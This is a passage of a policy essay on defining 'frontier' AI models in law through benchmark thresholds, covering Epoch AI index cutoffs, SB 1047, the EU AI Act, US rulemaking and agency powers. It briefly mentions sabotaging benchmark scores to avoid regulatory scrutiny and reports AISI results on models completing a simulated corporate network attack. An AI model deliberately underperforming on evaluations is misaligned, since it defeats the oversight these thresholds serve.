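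The definitions differ slightly in how they treat ties. A model that exactly equals the best of a year ago is a frontier model for Brundage and colleagues, but not under a definition that requires outperforming it. The phrase "widely deployed" also makes the year start when a model is widely available rather than when it is announced. These dates can differ. In *AI #192*, Zvi complained in October that Google had announced Gemini 4 Carbon before anyone outside the company could use it.

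A cutoff measured in years, such as the best model of a year ago, also has a technical advantage because it requires only ranking the models. A cutoff such as "14 points below the best" assumes that a point represents the same difference in ability everywhere on the scale. It also depends on the score of the newest model, which is usually the least certain.

### The one-year rule on Epoch AI's figures

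GPT-6 Astra was the best model on the ECI in September 2026, at about 167. The best model a year earlier was GPT-5, at 150, so that is the line. In the data Epoch AI collected on September 1, just before Astra's release, 41 models reach it. OpenAI has 12 of them, Anthropic seven, Google six, Meta and xAI three each, and Thinking Machines one. The other nine come from four Chinese companies: Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai.

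Some results near the cutoff of 150 look odd. Claude Opus 4.5 misses it by 0.03 points. Thinking Machines' Inkling-Small qualifies at 150.2, while the same company's Inkling does not, at 148.7. Excluding GPT-5, 19 models have a 90% band that includes 150, with seven scoring above the cutoff and 12 below. A confidence rule like those discussed in the previous section would either include all 19 or exclude all 19.

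The line clearly includes open-weight models. Kimi K3 is seven points above it and GLM-5.2 is two above. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and eight points since January 2026. At the usual rate of progress, eight points would take about seven months, which is still well under a year. Epoch AI also notes some evidence that developers of open-weight models train harder for the benchmarks, in which case the models' real lag is longer than it looks.

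The list changes if "a year behind" means a gap in score equal to one year's improvement. The best models have improved by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the line would be 167 − 14 = 153, and 11 of the 41 models would drop out. If Astra's score were 166 instead of 167, the line would be 152 and only seven would drop out, so a one-point disagreement about its score would affect four other models.

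A fixed line at the original GPT-4o, the reference model in Hobbhahn and colleagues' worked example, gives a far longer list. GPT-4o scores 128.8, and the last model in the data to score lower appeared in March 2025. The line would therefore include every newer model in the data, even OpenAI's small gpt-oss-20b, which scores 136.8. The choice of GPT-4o version would have mattered even in 2024, because later versions score up to 129.4. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, at 129.0, is above a line set at the original version but below one set at the highest-scoring version.

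The one-year rule also makes the line's future position known in advance, unlike a rule based on the current best model, because the models that will set it are already out. The last column counts only models in the September data, so it excludes newer ones such as Astra and Fable 5.2, which would rank at the top.

| From | Model that sets the line | Line | Models still covered |
|---|---|---|---|
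| August 7, 2026 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 41 |
| October 7, 2026 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 | 39 |
| November 18, 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 30 |
| December 11, 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 20 |
| February 5, 2027 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 | 13 |
| March 5, 2027 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 7 |

A developer could use this schedule to see months ahead whether a planned model would be covered. However, the line moves in jumps. On December 11 it rises by two points, and ten models leave the category that day.

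If the regulator updates the line only every six months, as Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest, the frontier moves about seven points between updates. A line of 150 set in early September would still apply in early March, when the rolling line would be 156.2. By then the frozen line would cover 28 models from the September data that were more than a year behind. This errs on the safe side, but "one year" becomes 18 months by the end of each period.

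### When the frontier moves on

The main objection to any relative line is that a model can leave the category without becoming less dangerous. Kimi K3 entered in July 2026 and will leave on March 5, 2027. It completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. It will be just as capable of this after it leaves, and nobody can withdraw it because its weights are public.

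Letting a model keep its status for life would solve only part of the problem, because Kimi K3 would stay covered but an equally capable model released in April 2027 would never be. A fixed floor would treat the two alike. The regulator would choose an ability level at which serious dangers begin and cover every model above it, however far the frontier had moved.

AISI's results suggest that a general index might mark such a level. GLM-5.2, at 152.0 on the ECI, and Claude Opus 4.6, at 155.0, never completed the attack. Kimi K3, at 157.3, completed it once, and GPT-5.5, at 158.7, three times. Four models are far too few to set a number, and a specialized model could be dangerous at a much lower score. A floor of 157 would start to matter in March 2027, when the rolling line rises above it.

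A drawback of a floor is that the list of models above it keeps growing. Gemini 3.7 Flash, from Google's cheaper line of models, already scores 157.1, and within a few years most new models would probably score above the floor. For models above the floor but well behind the frontier, the law could impose only the duties that address the danger in question, such as preventing cyberattacks, and keep the broader duties for models near the frontier.

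A change in the speed of progress also affects relative lines in opposite ways. Suppose no model beats Astra's 167 for a year. The one-year line rises to 167 in September 2027, and a model at 166 is no longer a frontier model, though it is better than almost everything the law covered a year before. A line set 14 points below the best score stays at 153 during that year, and more and more models cross it.

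If progress speeds up, the distance rule fails. A new model at 181 would immediately move its line from 153 to 167 and free nearly every competitor from its duties. The new model would not affect the one-year line, however, for 12 months.

A regulator could guard against all of these cases by using whichever of three lines is lowest. If $B(t)$ is the best score at time $t$ in years, $m$ is a margin and $F$ is the danger floor, the line is

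$$T(t) = \min\big(B(t-1),\; B(t) - m,\; F\big).$$

With a margin of seven points and a floor of 157, the three values in September 2026 are 150, 160 and 157. The lowest is 150, so the ordinary one-year line applies. After a year without progress, the values would be 167, 160 and 157, and the floor would apply. Without a floor, the line would stop rising at 160, which would still keep Astra's closest rivals in the category.

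## Whether the law can keep a benchmark threshold current

The formula at the end of the last section is useful only if someone has the legal power to update its numbers and replace tests that become outdated. None of the laws described so far sets a benchmark score, but American drafters have tried at least three times to write benchmark performance into law. Each draft faced the problem of keeping the threshold current.

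### SB 1047's benchmark clause

The best-known attempt is California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered every model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered models trained with fewer operations if they could reasonably be expected to perform at least as well as a 10^26 model from 2024 on benchmarks "commonly used" for leading models. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper on US law, explains that this clause was meant to keep highly capable models covered even if more efficient training brought them below the compute threshold.

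A developer planning a run of 3 × 10^25 operations in 2026 would have had to estimate how a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024 would score on the usual tests, predict its own model's scores (probably from smaller runs), and compare the two. Because the clause depended on expected performance, the developer could apply it before it had a finished model to test. That partly answers the complaint that benchmarks come too late to give early notice.

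But the reference model did not exist, because the most capable models of 2024 had used about 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer, and the first one above 10^26 came out in February 2025. Developers and the state would have had to compare real models with an extrapolation. The clause also didn't name the tests, the harness or an official to choose them, so two honest developers could have reached different answers about similar models. And because it fixed the standard at the level of 2024, it would have covered more models every year, like the line at GPT-4o in the previous section.

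Critics said the bill would stifle innovation, and the State Assembly amended it several times. The final version dropped the benchmark clause and required a model to have both 10^26 operations and a training cost above $100 million to be covered. A separate rule dealt with fine-tuned models. The table applies both versions to three invented models trained before 2027.

| Model | May 2024 text | Final text |
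|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^25 operations, as good as a 10^26 model from 2024 | Covered | Not covered |
| 2 × 10^26 operations, at a cost of $40 million | Covered | Not covered |
| 2 × 10^26 operations, at a cost of $200 million | Covered | Covered |

The benchmark clause would have widened the bill's coverage as training became more efficient, but the $100 million cost floor would have narrowed it as computing became cheaper. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* puts the cost of a 10^26 run in 2024 above $100 million. If that is right, the floor made no difference at first. On Heim and Koessler's optimistic estimate of $70 million, some runs would have fallen below the floor immediately. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the threshold for the number of operations, but changing the cost floor would have required a new statute.

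### Fixed scores

In 2023 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, proposed a law that would have required a federal license for frontier AI. One of several criteria was a score of 70% on MMLU, an older test of general knowledge. In the discussion below its announcement, the group explained that Llama 2, the best open model at the time, scored 68.9%, and that it saw little point in regulating weaker models when anyone could use Llama 2 instead.

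One critic replied that dozens of modified versions of Llama 2 already scored above 70%. Another pointed out that GPT-3.5, which was nowhere near causing a catastrophe, scored about 70%. The group answered that it wanted legal authority over any model that might be dangerous, that it would exempt existing open models and give clearly harmless ones a fast track, and that it could raise the threshold before the law passed. These answers are reasonable, but in giving them the group also conceded that the threshold was already a poor guide to the frontier when it was announced.

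In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy published *Model Legislation*, a full bill that would have created a new federal agency for frontier AI. According to Zvi's *RTFB*, which goes through the bill clause by clause, developers of "medium-concern" models (initially those trained with at least 10^24 operations) would have had to test them every month during training. If a model reached 80% on any of the listed benchmarks, the developer would have had to report the result and stop training. The model would then have counted as "high-concern" and needed permits.

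Monthly testing is useful whether or not the 80% figure is right. A developer can run a benchmark on a half-trained model, so a benchmark threshold can take effect before training ends, although by then the developer has committed its chips and money. The bill would also have made it a misdemeanor to sabotage a benchmark score to avoid scrutiny. Zvi thinks it should be a felony because it amounts to lying on an application.

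The threshold's weakness is that it combines a fixed score with the word "any". As models improve, nearly every new one above 10^24 operations would pass 80% on at least one benchmark. The bill required the agency to review its thresholds by September 1 each year and fix those that were inadequate. Zvi objects that the agency should also have to relax thresholds that are no longer necessary.

A commenter on the 2023 plan had suggested a different solution, in which an agency would decide each year what counts as the state of the art and set the trigger at a percentage of its performance. This is close to the rule based on distance from the best model, and it requires an agency with the power to make such decisions.

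### Updating the European definition

The EU's definition compares each model with the most advanced ones, so it needs no amendment when models improve. The Commission only has to update how it measures them. Article 51(3) lets it change the compute threshold and supplement the benchmarks and indicators by delegated act, a rule it adopts under a power the legislation grants. Maldonado notes in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that the provision names better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for doing so. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets the compute threshold at 10^25 operations.

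A benchmark threshold adopted in this way could support both of the Act's procedures for individual models. Suppose the Commission published a threshold of 150 on a capability index. A provider whose model used 4 × 10^25 operations but scored only 135 could cite the result as evidence that its model does not match the most advanced ones. If another model used 8 × 10^24 operations and scored 155, the Commission could cite that score when designating the model under Annex XIII. The annex also lists other criteria, so the Commission would not have to base its decision on the score alone.

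Without a published threshold, each side can choose its own tests. A provider that wants to avoid the category will pick the tests that make its model look weakest. The leading models' results on HLE and ARC-AGI-3 differ so much that the choice of tests can greatly change how capable a model appears. The Commission could still decide each case sensibly, but other developers would learn little from its decisions about whether their own models fall into the category.

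### American rulemaking

Congress seldom amends laws quickly, so a federal threshold that has to change would normally be in an agency regulation. By default, the agency must publish a proposal, take public comments, respond to them, publish the final rule, and wait 30 to 60 days before it takes effect. If the rule is economically significant, a White House office also reviews its costs and benefits, which typically adds several months.

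In *Defining “Frontier AI”*, Van Arsdale and Frazier (2023) cite agency estimates that issuing a rule takes from six months to more than four years. The Food and Drug Administration estimates that it takes an average of 3.5 years, and the Department of Transportation 1.5 years. A minor change to a definition might take less time.

At the recent pace of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, the best score rises by 7 points in six months, 21 in a year and a half, and 49 in three and a half years. Suppose an agency had proposed GPT-5's score of 150 as its threshold in August 2025, when that was the best score, and needed 18 months to finish the rule. The rule would take effect in February 2027, a year after the best models had reached 156.

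An agency can't keep a threshold current by citing an outside index that changes. A federal regulation must name the version it adopts, and later versions have no effect until the agency amends the rule. A regulation that cited the Artificial Analysis index in early September 2026 would have been two versions out of date about a week later.

Congress has more freedom. Its definition of a drug refers to the United States Pharmacopoeia, including future editions. It also adopted the toy safety standards of a private body, ASTM International, and required the Consumer Product Safety Commission to bring later revisions into its rules. Congress could similarly define frontier models by the current edition of a named set of tests.

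Congress can also shorten the procedure, for example by setting how often an agency must update a rule or by letting it take comments afterwards. Without such permission, an agency can skip steps only for "good cause". The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, waived the usual 30-day wait in October 2023 when it restricted sales of AI chips to China. Another agency relied on the exception for decades to issue weekly limits on the volume of farm commodities, because nobody could predict the weather and the market a month ahead. Benchmark thresholds are more like the farm limits, since a test can go from too hard to too easy within months. But a regulator that plans to change its threshold every six months can hardly claim that each change was unexpected, so express permission from Congress would be much safer.

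### Who interprets a vague definition

Agencies also now have less room to interpret vague statutes. Under the *Chevron* doctrine, federal courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous term. The Supreme Court ended this in 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means, and the agency's view counts only as far as it persuades them.

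*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* illustrates the change with a dispute over electric motors. A federal statute defined "small electric motor" loosely, and in 2010 the Department of Energy declared that the term covered motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that a motor above 1 horsepower was not small. The court found the statute ambiguous and upheld the department's reading because it was reasonable. Today the judges would choose the better of the two readings.

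A benchmark threshold would be easier to challenge in court than a horsepower limit. Suppose Congress regulated models that "match the most advanced", and an agency interpreted this as any model within 14 points of the best on a capability index. A developer 12 points behind would argue that its model doesn't match the most advanced, and a judge would have to decide how far behind the best a model can score and still match it.

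Congress can prevent such disputes by expressly telling the agency to define the term. The federal pesticide law, for example, defines pests to include any organism that the administrator declares to be one. The power has to be broad, because an agency permitted only to update compute thresholds might not be allowed to switch to another measure after a technical breakthrough.

A very wide power has its own risks. Under the major questions doctrine, courts require clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political significance. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has used the second doctrine to strike down statutes only twice, both times in 1935, but some commentators expect it to become stricter. A statute that says why it regulates frontier models and lists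 what the agency must consider would be in a good position under either doctrine. (Neither one applies to the EU.)

### The supercomputer precedent

The United States has already struggled to keep a technical threshold current. In the 1990s and early 2000s, its export controls defined a supercomputer by how many million theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary commercial computers soon passed the limit, and the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly to avoid hurting American manufacturers. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete. For several years the controls were ineffective at best, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*.

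Officials could raise a limit that was too low. But once the number of operations no longer identified the machines that mattered, no new limit would have helped, and they needed another measure.

A benchmark threshold can go out of date because its number is too low or because the benchmark itself no longer works as a measure. A threshold on a capability index may only need to be raised, but a saturated exam has to be replaced. Training compute thresholds can fail in the same two ways, though more slowly. A power to change the number is enough when the threshold covers more and more models, but distillation and long reasoning at the time of answering call for a different measure.

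### Existing and proposed powers

Under California's SB 53, only the Legislature can change which developers the law covers. The state's Department of Technology reports each year and recommends changes. An earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General make such changes by regulation, but legislators removed that power in response to opposition, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

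The Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released as a discussion draft in June 2026, has a similar arrangement. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the director of CAISI, the federal AI testing center, would recommend each year, starting in January 2028, whether to update key definitions. The Secretary of Commerce could also write rules to carry out the law, such as when a modification to a model counts as substantial.

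The FRONTIER Act would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security use rulemaking to raise, but not lower, the bill's thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, according to the July 2026 *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

| Law or proposal | Who acts | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Change the compute threshold and supplement the benchmarks |
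| SB 53 (California) | Department of Technology | Recommend changes to the Legislature each year |
| SB 1047, final text (vetoed) | Government Operations Agency | Change the compute thresholds from 2027, but not the cost floors |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Director of CAISI | Recommend changes to definitions each year from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Under Secretary of Commerce | Raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds |

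Neither federal proposal seems to have settled the matter by late 2026. In November, the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on implementing SB 53, still described the federal government as grappling with similar questions.

With a power only to raise thresholds, an Under Secretary can remove models from the law when too many have crossed the line, but can't bring in a capable model that stays below 10^26 operations because its developer trained it more efficiently. The summary says the thresholds should reach the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, and some of those developers may need less compute. It's also unclear whether an Under Secretary who raised the threshold to 10^27 by mistake could lower it again.

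The gap extends to the bill's emergency powers. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, but not on a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, because the bill doesn't count it as a frontier model, however dangerous it is. The bill would also bar states from adding new duties for AI developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting, so California could not fill the gap with its own benchmark threshold.

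The Center for AI Policy's bill had the opposite bias, since its yearly review was meant to catch thresholds that were too lax. A regulator needs to be able to tighten a threshold, loosen it and change the measure it uses. Of the powers in the table, only the European one clearly allows all three.

### Purpose in the statute, numbers in an edition

A workable American law could set the purpose and the comparative standard in the statute and require a named body to publish the tests, the protocol and the threshold on a schedule. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI took a similar approach. It described the models of concern in general terms and told the Department of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. Until the department did so, an interim threshold of 10^26 operations applied. The next administration revoked the order, which is a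 good reason to use a statute instead.

CAISI is the obvious candidate for the named body. Maldonado wants Congress to direct it to develop a capability-based definition in consultation with industry, and a process for updating it regularly. The Great American AI Act draft would give CAISI a statutory basis and funding, according to the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal law also calls for a stronger CAISI. OpenAI has a stake in who regulates it, and the same blueprint would stop states from making their own rules.

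Lawmakers would first have to define "frontier" in the statute. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* distinguishes models at or beyond the cutting edge from models above a certain level of risk. If lawmakers care about both, they should say so, because a body told only to track the cutting edge would have no clear authority to add a minimum level of risk.

Each edition would then name the tests and their versions, the harness, the token budget, the number of runs, the reference model and the threshold. With the one-year rule, the body could publish the line well in advance. In October 2026, for instance, it could have announced a line of 155.1 for January to June 2027, based on the score of GPT-5.2 Pro, which came out in December 2025. The rolling line will reach at least 158.6 by March, so the edition would cover a few older models for longer than necessary, but developers would have almost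 three months' warning.

American law already uses comparisons with a reference product. Makers of generic drugs can get a lighter review by showing that their product is sufficiently similar to an approved one. Van Arsdale and Frazier see a parallel with a comparative definition of frontier AI, but the parallel is loose because a drug's composition doesn't depend on the software around it.

If the body missed a deadline, the previous edition would stay in force, as SB 1047's final text provided for its compute thresholds. That is tolerable when the threshold is out of date, but not when a test has stopped working, because a leaked or badly broken exam could misclassify models in either direction. If a test failed this way, the statute could use a compute threshold until the next edition.

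The body would also need a way to act between editions. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Frontier AI Framework* (2026) proposes that developers report to the government on how far they have automated AI research, both every quarter and within four business days of a material change. It identifies automated AI research as the capability most likely to make development outpace a fixed review cycle. Such a report could trigger an early edition.

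Chemicals law suggests a way to avoid regularly updating a threshold. The Toxic Substances Control Act requires a license to make any "new" chemical, meaning one not on a list that the Environmental Protection Agency keeps up to date. A similar AI law would cover models with capabilities that regulators had not yet examined and stop covering them as officials became familiar with them, so the category would stay current. But someone would still have to decide whether a model's capabilities are new, probably by checking whether it scores higher than the models already on the list.

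### Certainty and accountability

Developers could fairly complain that they would not know their duties when they start training, because they would have to predict a score and hope that the regulator's test matches it. Both federal proposals include penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, so a developer whose model scores slightly below the threshold would still have reason to worry if a retest could put it slightly above.

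Two rules would remove most of the uncertainty. The edition of the tests in force on the day a model is released could govern that model, so that later changes would not create new duties for models already released. For models close to the line, duties could begin when the regulator notifies the developer of the official test result. A company could release a model's weights before that notice arrives, so it would be reasonable to require the official test before any open-weight release.

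Accountability is harder to secure. Whoever chooses the tests decides which companies have duties, even though the choice can look purely technical. If a statute automatically followed a private index such as the one from Artificial Analysis, a company that answers to its customers would be setting the scope of federal law. The toy precedent shows that Congress can make a law follow a private body's standards, but ASTM's standards do not rank manufacturers against each other.

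A public body would answer to Congress, but it could also favor companies it likes. In his review of the 2024 bill, Zvi argues that purely technical rules are too easy to game, while rules that leave room for judgment let officials pick winners and losers. A published benchmark threshold is a fair compromise, since the body uses its judgment when writing each edition and then applies that edition to everyone. The body would still have some discretion over retests and over which harnesses count.

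The 2024 bill tried to keep the regulator independent by barring its senior officials from owning AI stocks, from having worked at a frontier developer in the previous three years, and from lobbying for three years after leaving. Zvi worries that this is too harsh, and few people are qualified for the work. By the time *Trust but Verify* came out, one of its writers had moved to Anthropic, another to the California Office of Emergency Services, and one of its advisers to OpenAI. A regulator that excluded everyone with such connections might struggle to find staff who can run the tests.

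Some critics doubt that any agency could keep up. One commenter on the Center for AI Policy's plan expected officials to be at least six months behind even in a national emergency, and years behind otherwise. Given how long rulemaking takes on average, this is a serious objection to ordinary procedure. It is a weaker objection to a body whose statute sets a deadline for updates and a default that applies if the body misses it.

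Most ways of making the body accountable also slow it down. A comment period before every edition, a White House review and a vote in Congress would together bring back the delays that the schedule was meant to avoid. Taking comments after publication and making any changes in the next edition would cause less delay. The body could also publish results under both the old and the new edition for every model near the threshold, so that Congress, the courts and competitors could see whether a company gained or lost duties because its model changed or because the tests did.
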